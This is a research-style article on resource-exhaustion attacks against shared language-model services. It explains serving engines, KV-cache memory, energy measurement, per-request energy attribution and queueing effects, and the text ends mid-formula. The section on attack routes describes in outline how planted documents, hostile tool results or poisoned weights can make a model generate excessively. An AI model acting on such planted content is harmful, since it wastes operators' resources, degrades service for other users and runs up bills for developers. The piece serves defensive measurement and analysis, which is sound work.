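# Resource-exhaustion attacks on cloud language-model services, and whether operators can detect them

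## How shared language-model services work and what an attacker can exhaust

A resource-exhaustion attack makes a language-model service use far more computing time, memory or energy than a task needs. The attacker may use an ordinary-looking prompt, a document that the model reads during the task, or a model that someone has tampered with. Most people reach large language models through shared cloud services, where a company runs the model on a pool of graphics processors (GPUs) and processes many customers' requests on the same chips at the same time. Customers who share GPUs are called co-tenants. Heavy work for one co-tenant takes capacity from the pool and costs money.

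Security researchers have studied these attacks under several names. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "latency attack" as the general term and counts "sponge attack" and "slowdown attack" among its synonyms. All these attacks work because some requests use hundreds of times more of a service's resources than others, and the text of a request partly determines how much it uses.

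### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The serving engine is the software that schedules many users' requests on the same GPUs. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the August 2025 code of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. The engine first converts the prompt into tokens, attaches settings such as the maximum output length, and puts the request in a waiting queue. When there is room, the scheduler moves the request to the running queue.

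The GPU then processes the request in two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, normally in one pass, and produces the first output token. The user's wait for that token is the time to first token (TTFT). In decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on all the tokens before it. The average interval between tokens in this phase is the time per output token (TPOT). Decode ends when the model emits an end token, the output contains a stop string the customer specified, or the request reaches a length limit. The engine then returns the request's memory to a shared pool.

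Operators cannot know for certain in advance how many decode steps a request will take. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, lists this uncertainty among the main difficulties of scheduling, since output length depends on both the prompt and the model. Any attack that works by prolonging the output exploits it.

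### Why memory traffic limits decode

Prefill and decode run the same model but strain different parts of the GPU. During prefill, the GPU fetches a portion of the model's weights from memory and applies it to all the prompt tokens together. During decode, the GPU processes only one new token at a time for each request but must still fetch nearly all the weights, so its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for data.

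*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this with the roofline model, a standard upper bound on the speed of a computation:

speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the program performs per byte fetched. When I is small enough that B × I is below P, faster arithmetic would not help.

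In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured I in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B on Nvidia A100 GPUs. It fell from about 95 operations per byte in prefill to about 8 in decode. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates a roughly hundredfold drop for Qwen3. The estimates differ partly because the first covers only feed-forward layers.

Generating an output token takes much longer than processing a prompt token. With Qwen2.5-32B on one A100, Wang and colleagues recorded 1.24 seconds of prefill for a prompt of 4,096 tokens, or about 0.3 milliseconds per token. In a chat workload with 128 tokens of output, each output token took about 45 milliseconds, some 150 times as long. Their throughput figures imply that the GPU was handling one request at a time, so the ratio would be smaller on a busy server. Output tokens also used more energy. Each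 additional one used about 1.72 joules on one A100, while the total for a 256-token answer stayed near 440 joules when the prompt grew from 16 to 2,048 tokens. They sampled power only every 100 milliseconds, which may understate the energy used by a short prefill, but the energy used by output is still clear.

Operators reduce the cost per token by running many requests in one batch, so the GPU fetches the model's weights once for all of them. Qwen's published files for its Qwen3-8B model total 16.4 GB. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second would need about 8 milliseconds to fetch them, whether the batch held one request or fifty. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, does not benefit from batching in the same way, because the GPU must read a separate history for each request.

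### The KV cache

To generate a token, the attention layers use two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them at each step would be wasteful, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory as the KV cache. The cache grows with every token of the prompt and the output, and the request holds it until it finishes or the engine evicts it. Its size in bytes per token is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

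The 2 stands for the key and the value. A KV head is one of the parallel sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector. *vToken* (2026) uses the number of attention heads in the formula, which is correct when each attention head has its own keys and values. In many newer models, several attention heads share one set, so the formula needs the number of KV heads instead.

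The dimensions below come from the specification that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B and from a copy of the Llama-3.3-70B configuration on Hugging Face.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 80 |
| KV heads | 8 | 8 |
| Head dimension | 128 | 128 |
| Bytes per value | 2 | 2 |
| KV cache per token | 147,456 bytes | 327,680 bytes |
| Maximum length in the configuration | 40,960 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
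| KV cache at that length | 6.0 GB | 42.9 GB |

vLLM's deployment guide *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* provides a check on the Llama figure. It gives 160 KiB (163,840 bytes) per token for a cache that stores each value in one byte, exactly half the size in the table.

Sharing keys and values has greatly reduced the memory each token needs. Kwon and colleagues calculated 800 KB per token for OPT-13B, an older model with less than a fifth of Llama's parameters. But OPT-13B could handle only 2,048 tokens, so its largest possible request took about 1.6 GB. The maximum request length has since grown faster than memory per token has fallen, and one full-length Llama request now needs more memory than some GPUs have.

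In the deployment guide, vLLM reports room for about 550,000 tokens of KV cache on a single AMD MI300X, with both the weights and the cache in 8-bit form. That is enough for about 550 customers with a thousand tokens each, but only four at the maximum length.

A long KV cache uses memory bandwidth as well as space, because the GPU rereads it at every decode step. Once the active requests on a Qwen3-8B server total about 110,000 tokens, each step reads roughly as much KV cache as model weights.

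### Batches, queues and preemption

Early serving systems formed a batch of requests and kept it together until the longest answer was complete. Current engines use continuous batching, which reschedules requests at each generation step. Finished requests leave immediately and waiting ones can join at the next step, so a short request does not have to wait for a long one in the same batch.

According to Gordic, vLLM's scheduler serves running requests first, then gives the rest of a per-step token budget to waiting prompts, either in order of arrival or by priority. If a prompt is too long for the budget, the engine splits its prefill over several steps so that it doesn't take up a whole step. According to vLLM's documentation, *Optimization and Tuning*, a larger budget shortens the wait for a first token but makes tokens arrive less smoothly for users whose answers are already being generated.

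Every request also needs memory for its KV cache. Older engines reserved enough for the maximum possible length, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in such systems held actual token data. vLLM instead allocates memory in small blocks, by default of 16 tokens, as a request grows. This lets many more requests run together, but the engine can admit a set of requests that will not fit in memory if they all grow long.

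When the blocks run out, the engine preempts a running request, evicting it from GPU memory and resuming it later. The 2023 design evicted the most recent arrivals first and could either copy their cache to ordinary computer memory or discard it. Current versions of vLLM discard the cache by default and recompute it when space is available again. Recomputation is faster than the original decode because the engine can run a single prefill over the prompt and partial answer together, but it still repeats work. On the 32-billion-parameter set-up above, a request evicted at 4,096 tokens would need about 1.24 seconds of additional GPU time before it produced anything new.

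Scarce memory can also hold up the waiting queue. If the first request in line needs more blocks than are free, the engine may hold every request behind it, including those that would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. Whether one customer's long request harms others depends heavily on such shortages. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found little delay to other users' first tokens while memory was plentiful.

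The simplest protection is an output cap, a maximum number of tokens for one generation. On Llama-3.3-70B, a cap of 4,096 tokens limits the growth of the KV cache during decode to about 1.3 GB. The cap doesn't limit the length of the prompt or the number of requests. It also cuts off legitimate long answers. This is awkward for models that generate reasoning tokens before the answer, intermediate text that customers often pay for without seeing, because those tokens usually count towards the cap.

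### The layers of a cloud deployment

The serving engine is one part of a larger stack. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) reviews that stack, from GPU sharing through cluster scheduling to the gateways in front of the models. For questions of responsibility, dividing the stack by party is more useful. The end user sends a request to a product. The application developer builds the product, writes its standing instructions and connects it to documents and tools. A gateway passes the developer's calls to one or more models and may enforce budgets or rate limits. The model provider runs the model and the serving engine, and the cloud host supplies the GPUs, network and power. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a developer who rents GPUs and runs a downloadable model is also the model provider. Any party that runs a layer of the service is an operator, and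 each operator sees only part of the resources a request uses.

### What counts as a resource-exhaustion attack

A resource-exhaustion attack is any input, content or model tampering by which an attacker tries to make a service use far more compute, memory or energy than the task needs. The definition requires both the intent and the excess. A customer who asks for a fifty-page report may occupy a GPU for as long as an attacker does, but the report requires those tokens. GPU counters would not distinguish the two cases.

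Researchers usually express the excess as an amplification factor, which is resource use under attack divided by that of a comparable normal request. The factor depends on which resource is measured, so it means little unless the resource is named. If a 500-token prompt to Qwen3-8B normally yields 500 tokens of output and an attacker gets 10,000, output rises 20-fold, while the peak KV cache rises from 1,000 tokens to 10,500, or 10.5-fold. Memory traffic grows by a larger factor because each step rereads a longer history. Generating T tokens after a prompt of n tokens requires about nT + T²/2 reads of a cached token. In a batch of 50, with each request assigned a fiftieth of the traffic for the weights, the request's total memory traffic rises from about 0.22 to 11.4 terabytes, roughly 50-fold.

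In a conventional denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests that they overwhelm the network or use up the server's connections. According to Gu and colleagues, attacks on language models differ mainly in how much work each request triggers, since one well-formed message of normal size can set off a great deal of computation. Ten requests that produce 10,000 tokens each generate as much output as a thousand requests that produce 100 each, but a filter that counts requests would register only a hundredth as many. An attacker can also combine the two methods by sending large numbers of requests that each need a lot of computation.

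Crashes caused by software bugs are also different from resource exhaustion. In the "ping of death", a short message made a server fail because its code handled the message wrongly, and a patch fixed the bug. A service under a resource-exhaustion attack may be working as designed. The distinction is less clear when a bug makes software consume memory without limit, and security databases often call those bugs "resource exhaustion" as well.

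A denial-of-wallet attack mainly harms its victim by running up their bill, and the service may stay fast for everyone. At a price of $1.50 per million output tokens, a response with 10,000 unwanted tokens adds 1.5 cents, and 100,000 such responses add $1,500. If an application developer pays by the token and charges users a flat fee or nothing, the developer bears that loss, while the model provider is paid for the wasted work. The same requests can also slow a shared server.

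### The closest classical relative

The best precedent is the algorithmic complexity attack, in which a small, valid input triggers an unusually large amount of computation. Crosby and Wallach demonstrated it on hash tables, a common structure for storing and finding data, in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003). A hash table distributes its entries over many slots, so adding one normally takes constant time. If an attacker chooses entries that all land in the same slot, the program must search a growing list for each new entry, and adding n entries takes time proportional to n² instead of n.

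The effect varied greatly from program to program. Perl took almost two hours to load the hostile data, compared with two seconds for comparable data. The Bro intrusion-detection system dropped as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes of an attack that needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. The Squid web cache slowed much less, taking 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to load about 143,000 addresses. A severe worst case in one component did not always slow the whole program severely, and the same may be true of language-model services.

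Gu and colleagues regard attacks on neural networks as a specialized form of this older type. The comparison is helpful, but the older remedy carries over less well. Crosby and Wallach could recommend hash functions that an attacker cannot predict, with little effect on ordinary users. For operations that inherently take a lot of computation, such as decryption on secure web servers, they suggested that it may make sense to require some work from the client first. Long generation is closer to decryption, because customers want it and no method that uses less computation gives the same answer in every case, so operators must rely mostly on limits. One name server that Crosby and Wallach examined already abandoned any search after 100 entries, much as an output cap ends a generation.

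### Resources at stake and routes in

An attacker can try to use up any of the following:

- Compute time: GPU seconds for reading long prompts, generating extra tokens and repeating work after preemption.
- KV cache: the GPU memory that every active request occupies until it finishes or the engine evicts it.
- Memory bandwidth: the capacity to move weights and cached tokens to the arithmetic units at each decode step.
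- Energy: the electricity for all this work, which rises with the number of output tokens.
- Money: token charges, rented GPU hours or additional machines that a service starts automatically under load.

The route by which an attack arrives is a separate question from the resource it consumes, and the same endless answer can have any of these origins:

- Prompt: the attacker sends the costly text directly or types it into somebody's application.
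- Retrieved content: the attacker plants text in a web page or document that an application later gives to the model.
- Tool: an external program that the model calls returns oversized results or prompts further calls.
- Model weights: the attacker poisons the training data or alters the model file, so that the model itself tends to run on.

The route also affects how an operator can safely respond to an attack. If an attacker sends prompts through their own account, the operator can suspend it without harming anyone else. But when the attack comes through a document, a tool or a supplied model, the resource-heavy requests come from an ordinary customer, and suspending that customer's account cuts off a victim of the attack.

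## Measurement studies: how compute, memory and energy costs are recorded

An amplification factor is only as reliable as the measurements used to calculate it. For a language-model service, most of these come from the serving engine and the GPU's driver software. The serving engine counts tokens and records when each request starts and finishes. The driver software reports how busy the GPU is, how much memory programs have claimed and how much power the chip draws, but it does not break these figures down by request.

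| Measure | Usual instrument | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Engine's count for each request | Equal counts can take very different amounts of time and energy |
| TTFT | Timestamps at the engine or the client | Combines time in the queue with prefill |
| TPOT | The same timestamps | An average conceals pauses |
| Throughput | Engine's totals over an interval | In tokens, unwanted output counts as production |
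| KV-cache occupancy | Engine's record of memory blocks in use | A full cache may mean an attack or ordinary demand |
| GPU utilization | Driver | Covers time busy, not work done |
| Power | Driver's sensor reading | Often an average over a whole second |
| Energy | Driver's cumulative counter | One total for everything on the GPU |

### Tokens, delays and throughput

Token counts are exact, and customers' bills depend on them, but they are a poor guide to energy use. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU energy per output token ranged from 0.19 to 84.8 joules across the settings tested, a 447-fold spread. The low figure came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model processing 16 requests together on an H200 GPU. The high figure came from an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 processing a single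 request with 8,192 input tokens and ten output tokens. Part of the spread arises because the paper divides all the energy, including that used to process the input (prefill), by the number of output tokens alone.

An attack that prolongs the answer does not change the attacking request's own time to first token (TTFT). TTFT is more useful for measuring the effect on co-tenants, whose requests may have to wait in the queue. A long prompt can also increase TTFT, so an investigator needs a separate measurement of queueing time or has to compare prompts of the same length.

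TPOT is an average, so it can hide a long pause. Suppose an engine preempts a request partway through a 1,000-token answer, then takes 1.24 seconds to recompute the request's KV cache, the prefill time given earlier for 4,096 tokens on one A100. If the other tokens arrive every 45 milliseconds, the average rises only to about 46 milliseconds, even though the user sees the text stop for more than a second. The longest gap between tokens, or a high percentile of the gaps, would show the pause.

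Throughput also needs a unit. A server that generates 2,000 tokens per second can complete four 500-token answers every second. If the answers grow to 10,000 tokens and throughput in tokens stays the same, the server completes one every five seconds. Throughput in completed requests, which is closer to what customers experience, falls 20-fold.

### Why a busy GPU may do little useful work

The usual GPU-utilization figure is the share of a sampling period during which at least one kernel (a small GPU program) was running. A kernel that uses only part of the chip counts as much as one that uses all of it, and a kernel still counts as running while it waits for data from memory.

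GPU utilization can read 100% during decode even when the GPU is doing a small fraction of the arithmetic it is capable of. In the A100 measurements described earlier, the feed-forward layers performed about 8 operations per byte fetched during decode. An H100 can fetch 3.35 terabytes per second, so at that ratio it could perform about 27 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of its peak for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Utilization also includes wasted work, such as recomputing an evicted KV cache or generating text that an attacker never intends to read.

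Long outputs can lower the share of time a GPU is active. Vellaisamy and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 four prompts of 2,048 tokens each. The GPU was active 97.9% of the time when the model produced one token per prompt, but 56.9% when it produced 128. Decoding consists of many short steps, and the GPU can sit idle while the host processor prepares the next one. They ran the models in the Transformers library, and a serving engine would probably leave fewer gaps. But an operator who watches only for saturated GPUs could miss long generations on a set-up like theirs.

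NVIDIA's driver library can break down GPU utilization by process, meaning each separate program running on the GPU. This does little to show how much each customer uses, because one serving engine handles all its customers' requests in the same process or group of processes.

### Reserved memory and occupied memory

Memory readings have a similar problem. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for these driver functions, defines used memory on Linux as the total allocated by active programs. At start-up, vLLM allocates most of the GPU's memory and divides what remains after loading the model weights into KV-cache blocks. The driver then reports a nearly full GPU regardless of how many customers are connected.

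The inference engine records how many KV-cache blocks are in use, which gives the cache's real occupancy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this record to diagnose a slow system. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model handled video, batches shrank and energy per token rose because the host processor could not convert video into model input fast enough. A memory shortage can cause the same symptoms, but KV-cache occupancy would then have been high, and it had fallen.

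Peak occupancy also understates a long request's memory use because it ignores how long the request holds that memory. In the earlier example, an attack on Qwen3-8B lengthened the answer to a 500-token prompt from 500 to 10,000 tokens, and the peak KV cache grew 10.5-fold. Multiplying average occupancy by the number of decode steps gives about 375,000 token-steps for the normal request and 55 million for the attack, roughly 147 times as much if each step takes the same time. The 147-fold ratio is a better measure of the harm to a shared pool, since other requests can't use those blocks while the attack holds them.

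### NVIDIA's two energy interfaces

NVIDIA's NVML library gives researchers two ways to measure energy. They can read a counter of cumulative energy, in millijoules, before and after a run and subtract, so the total does not depend on how often they sample. Or they can sample power, in milliwatts, repeatedly during the run and integrate the readings over time.

According to NVIDIA, the standard power call returns instantaneous power on the GA100 chip and older chips, and a one-second average on all other GPUs of the Ampere generation and later. Programs can request either value explicitly through separate fields, but a tool that makes the standard call on an H100 gets the average. Polling it every 50 milliseconds yields twenty readings a second, each averaged over a full second.

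A short prefill barely changes a power reading averaged over one second. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded 5.99 joules over 25 milliseconds on an H100 for a 512-token prompt and one output token. That is an average of about 238 watts, compared with roughly 145 watts when the GPU held the model but was idle. If the GPU were idle for the rest of the second, the averaged reading would rise by about 2 watts. They therefore took their energy figures from the cumulative counter and used the power readings only as a diagnostic.

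Even a perfect power reading would not show how much energy a long request uses, because power does not account for duration. A request that runs ten times as long at the same wattage uses ten times the energy. This is the main reason the settings with a 447-fold spread in energy per token differed only 2.8-fold in power.

### Energy per token and energy per request

Three recent studies measure inference energy differently, and their figures in joules are not interchangeable. To approximate production conditions, Chung and colleagues tested 46 models on seven tasks, including image and video generation, in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. For language models, they ran vLLM, waited until the batch was full, and divided the energy used during that steady period by the number of tokens generated. This gives the average energy per token on a busy, well-tuned server but does not measure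 the energy used by individual requests.

Answers to graduate-level science questions, with reasoning switched on, averaged 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules across the models on B200 GPUs. Ordinary chat averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules. The answers were about ten times as long and used 25 times the energy. Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning, shows where the extra factor comes from:

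| Qwen 3 32B on one B200 | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token, largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J | 2,192 J |

Long answers use more energy per token, even at the same batch size, because their KV caches are larger. Larger caches also leave room for fewer requests in a batch, and across models, larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five.

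In these runs, which involved no attacker, changing the task raised energy per answer 23-fold on the same model and GPU. An energy amplification factor of 20 is therefore little evidence of an attack's effect if the attack was on a reasoning service and the comparison request was ordinary chat.

Vellaisamy and colleagues had tighter control over each request. They used random prompts of fixed length, disabled the end token so that the model always produced the required number of tokens, and averaged the energy over five runs. For a given model, batch and prompt length, they modelled the batch's energy as

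E(N) = E_fixed + N × E_step

where N is the number of output tokens per request, E_fixed covers prefill and set-up, and E_step is the energy of one decode step for the whole batch. Dividing by more tokens spreads the fixed part more thinly. With 16 requests and prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model used 7.46 joules per token for ten-token answers and 0.72 for 512-token answers. Total energy meanwhile rose from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. On a chart of joules per token, an attack that lengthened those answers would look like a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

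The straight line fits only a limited range. It was off by more than a quarter for some ten-token measurements, and it fails for very long outputs, as the cache grows. With 512-token prompts and 16 requests, the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.548 joules per token for 128-token answers and 2.358 for 8,192-token answers, so an answer 64 times as long took about 275 times as much energy. A serving engine with more efficient attention might narrow the gap. On a 3-billion-parameter model, a faster attention method called FlashAttention-2 reduced energy per token by 13% to 52%, and it saved the most for long prompts in large batches.

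Neither study measured the rest of the server. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined GPU readings with readings from sensors for the processor, its memory and the whole machine. It tested models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on H100 servers, using four inference engines. It labelled each power sample as prefill or decode, so the energy of each phase could be totalled. For Llama 3 70B, energy per token roughly tripled when prompts grew from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Storing the 405-billion-parameter model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saved about 30% of the energy. A model with 70 times as many parameters needed only 7.3 times the energy per token, which contradicts the paper's claim that energy grows faster than model size.

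The phase labels suit a test in which the whole batch moves from prefill to decode together. With continuous batching, one step can process one customer's prompt and generate another's output, so a single label would be wrong for one of them. If the GPU figures come from the one-second power average, energy from a short prefill will also be counted in the decode total.

None of these totals shows how much energy a task needed, which is part of the definition of an attack. Vellaisamy and colleagues came closest to measuring this by varying the limit on reasoning tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the limit from 64 to 1,024 increased Qwen3-8B's energy per request on an H100 about 7.4-fold, and accuracy rose from 26% to 69%. On a set of science questions, the same change used 4.3 times the energy, but accuracy rose only from 90% to 94%. Most of the extra energy on the science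 questions therefore did little to improve accuracy, even though no attack was involved.

### What GPU-only energy leaves out

A GPU's energy counter excludes the host processor, main memory, network equipment, fans and cooling. Chung and colleagues cite estimates that accelerators account for 50% to 70% of data-centre power, and Niu and colleagues report that GPUs use over 60% of the energy in their servers. Based on the 50% to 70% range, 100 joules at the GPU implies 143 to 200 joules for the facility.

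Measuring only the GPU's energy does not change an amplification factor if the energy used by everything else grows in proportion. The factor becomes inaccurate when the extra work happens outside the GPU, as with video preprocessing or tools that run on other machines, because the GPU counter then records mostly the electricity the chip draws while it waits.

Studies also differ in whether they count idle electricity, which is used to keep a model ready. Vellaisamy and colleagues include it in their totals, and where they estimated it, it made up a median of 51.6% of measured request energy. Some other researchers subtract it, reasoning that no request caused it. Two sound studies of the same request could therefore report energy figures that differ by a factor of two.

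### Dividing a batch's energy among its requests

On a shared server, the energy counter records one total for perhaps fifty customers. Their requests share work, such as fetching the model's weights, and no physical fact assigns that work to one customer. The energy of a single request therefore depends on how it is defined as well as on what is measured.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, built a system called JouleShare to measure a fair division. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint cost. The rule imagines the requests joining the batch one at a time, charges each with the energy it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

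φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ E(S ∪ {i}) − E(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of requests that does not contain request i, including the empty set. E(S) is the energy measured when the server handles only the requests in S, |S| is the number of requests in S, and n is the number in the batch. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

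With two requests the calculation is short. Suppose request A has a prompt of 1,800 tokens and an answer of 100, and B has a prompt of 100 and an answer of 400. Served alone, A uses 50 joules and B uses 110. Served together they use 120. (The figures are invented for the example.)

- If A joins first it adds 50 joules, and if it joins second it adds 120 − 110 = 10. Its Shapley share is the average, 30 joules.
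- If B joins first it adds 110 joules, and if it joins second it adds 120 − 50 = 70. Its share is 90 joules.

The shares add up to 120 joules. A simpler rule divides the total in proportion to tokens. A has 1,900 of the 2,400 tokens, so it gets 95 joules and B gets 25, nearly the reverse of the first split. This rule assumes that a prompt token and an output token use the same energy. A third rule divides the total in proportion to what each request would use alone, which gives A 37.5 joules and B 82.5. That is much closer to the first split, but an operator would have to run every request a second time by itself.

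Luo and colleagues measured how large such errors are in practice, using 80 groups of eight requests drawn from chat, long documents, reasoning problems and artificial mixtures. They ran every subset of each group through vLLM on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, once as fixed batches and once with continuous batching. To calculate the error, they added up the absolute differences from the Shapley shares and divided by the batch's energy. This counts each misattributed joule twice, once for the request that should have received it and once for the request that did, so an error of 0.44 means that 22% of the energy was attributed to the wrong requests.

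| Rule | Error, fixed batches | Error, continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to tokens | 0.440 | 0.458 |
| In proportion to energy when run alone | 0.163 | 0.207 |
| JouleShare's trained estimator | 0.116 | 0.177 |

The token rule did well on chat, where requests resemble one another, with errors of about 0.1 to 0.2. It did worst on mixtures of long and short requests, where its error reached 0.925 for one model. In the most extreme group, it assigned 2,528 joules to a request with 8,254 prompt tokens, although the request's Shapley share was 975 joules. It assigned 122 joules to another request in that group, which had 39 prompt tokens, 376 output tokens and a Shapley share of 533 joules. This second request had the short prompt and long answer typical of an output-prolonging attack, and the token rule understated its energy more than fourfold.

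The exact calculation requires 2⁸ − 1 = 255 separate runs for a group of eight requests, and the full experiment needed 40,800. A group of 16 would require 65,535 runs, and a group of 50 would require about 10¹⁵. For groups of 16, Luo and colleagues instead sampled the orders in which requests join, which still took 83,456 runs for eight groups under the two batching methods. The token rule's error stayed close to 0.5.

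No operator could do this for live traffic, so the researchers trained a small linear model to predict the Shapley shares from prompt and output lengths, which takes about 0.003 milliseconds per request. The linear model's error rose to 0.185 on types of work absent from its training data, and to 0.283 for groups of 16 under continuous batching, still well below the token rule's error. But every answer in the experiment was at most 512 tokens long. Attacks often produce thousands of tokens, where energy per token climbs steeply, and the linear model's accuracy at those lengths is unknown.

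Their energy readings are also limited because they sampled power every 100 milliseconds and subtracted idle power, instead of using the cumulative energy counter. The main tests ran on an A800, where the standard call returns instantaneous power because the card uses the GA100 chip. Checks on an A40 and an H100, where the same call returns a one-second average, gave similar errors for the token rule. Repeated runs of the same subset varied by only about 1%. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

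The Shapley value suits billing, because the shares add up to the total and identical requests are charged the same. To assess an attack, one could instead calculate the energy the operator would have saved if the request had never arrived. In the two-request example, that is 10 joules for A and 70 for B, which leaves 40 of the 120 joules unassigned. A study that reports the energy of one request in a batch needs to name the definition it used, because the same readings can give 10, 30, 37.5 or 95 joules for A.

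### A minimum set of metrics

Studies of attacks have so far chosen their measures freely, which makes their results hard to compare. In a survey of the field, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, propose that each study report at least one metric from each of three levels where possible:

- Model: output length or the time taken to answer.
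- Hardware: GPU utilization or memory utilization.
- Service: throughput, meaning requests or tasks completed per unit of time.

Reporting all three levels would distinguish a prompt that only produces long text from one that reduces a server's capacity. The hardware level is the weakest part of the proposal because, on an engine that reserves its memory at start-up, both of its metrics could stay near 100% before and during an attack. KV-cache occupancy would be more informative. The proposal also includes no energy metric, so a study could follow it fully without recording how much electricity an attack used.

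## Theory: when one costly request harms other users

A resource-intensive request can harm other users by delaying the first token of their answers or by slowing answers that the server is already generating. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate both effects. The estimates depend heavily on whether the server handles requests one at a time or in a shared batch, and on how much GPU memory is free.

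### A server that handles one request at a time

Suppose requests arrive at random and a single server takes them in order of arrival. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before service begins:

E[W] = λ E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ = λ E[S]

Here λ is the average number of requests that arrive per second, S is the time needed to serve a request, and E[ ] denotes an average. The utilization ρ is the share of time the server is busy. It must stay below 1, or the queue grows without limit.

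With 0.5 requests per second, each taking exactly 1 second:

- E[S] = 1, so ρ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- E[S²] = 1.
- E[W] = 0.5 × 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 seconds.

If 1% of the requests take 30 seconds instead:

- E[S] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 1.29, so ρ = 0.645.
- E[S²] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 900 = 9.99.
- E[W] = 0.5 × 9.99 / (2 × 0.355) ≈ 7.0 seconds.

The server's total work rises by only 29%, but the mean wait rises 14-fold. Most of the increase in the wait comes from E[S²], where a 30-second request counts 900 times as much as a one-second request. More requests arrive while a long request is running, and each of them waits longer on average for it to finish.

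*A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length* (Yang, Jiao and Xu, 2024) applied the formula to language models. On an A100 GPU, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took 2.91 seconds to produce 128 tokens and 23.47 seconds to produce 1,024. Lengthening the prompt from 64 to 512 tokens added only about a second to a 512-token answer. Service time therefore depends mainly on output length, so an output cap limits it directly. In the example above, ending every request after 10 seconds would cut the mean wait from 7.0 seconds to 1.1.

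Caps also affect legitimate users. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, lowering the cap from 3,000 tokens to 1,600 reduced the mean wait by 59%, to 23 seconds. About 29% of requests in this simulation needed more than 1,600 tokens, although they say caps restrict a very small fraction of requests.

### How continuous batching changes the result

A batch of 16 requests might contain fifteen that need 100 output tokens and one that needs 10,000. An early serving system would keep the batch together for all 10,000 steps. Yang and colleagues also modelled a scheme that returns each short answer as soon as it finishes but starts the next batch only after the longest one. This helps the fifteen short requests, but requests still in the queue must wait for the long answer. With continuous batching, fifteen waiting requests can join the batch at step 101.

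*Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025) describes continuous batching as a form of processor sharing, in which all active requests make progress at once. In the simplest version, the server divides its speed equally among them, and a request that needs x seconds of work takes x / (1 − ρ) seconds on average. Variation in the length of other requests no longer affects this average, except through the total load ρ.

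| Mean time to complete a one-second request | No long requests | 1% take 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in order of arrival | 1.5 s | 8.0 s |
| Equal processor sharing | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |

A language-model server can do better than equal sharing because it fetches the model's weights once for the whole batch, so an extra request slows the others by less than it would under equal sharing. But the simple model doesn't limit how many requests can run together, while a GPU's memory does. Mitzenmacher and Shahout identify the growing KV cache as one of the main differences between language-model servers and standard queues.

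### Three propositions about a shared server

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, by Wang and colleagues, states three propositions about how a long request affects other customers on the same system. They assume vLLM's default setup at the time, in which all customers share one KV-cache pool, none has a quota, and requests are admitted in order of arrival.

**Proposition 1. An attacking request adds little delay to other users' first tokens while places and memory are free.** Suppose a batch has B places, utilization is below 1 − 1/B, and memory is plentiful. An attacking request then raises another user's expected time to first token (TTFT) by at most its own prefill time divided by B. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. The bound does not depend on output length, because a long generation occupies only one place and other requests can still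 use the rest.

The proof is approximate, and the bound can fail near its utilization limit. At 93% utilization, ordinary requests need an average of 14.88 of the 16 places, which leaves 1.12 spare. A very long attacking request occupies one place and leaves only 0.12 spare. In a standard queue with several servers, the mean wait would rise more than ninefold if the attack lasted long enough. At half load, losing one place would have almost no effect.

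The bound also applies to a single attacking request. If a 400-second generation starts every 20 seconds, these requests will need an average of 20 places, more than the batch has. Output length matters a great deal here because it determines how many of these requests overlap.

**Proposition 2: decode time rises roughly in a straight line with the total KV cache in use.** The time for one decode step is approximately

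T ≈ a × F / BW + b

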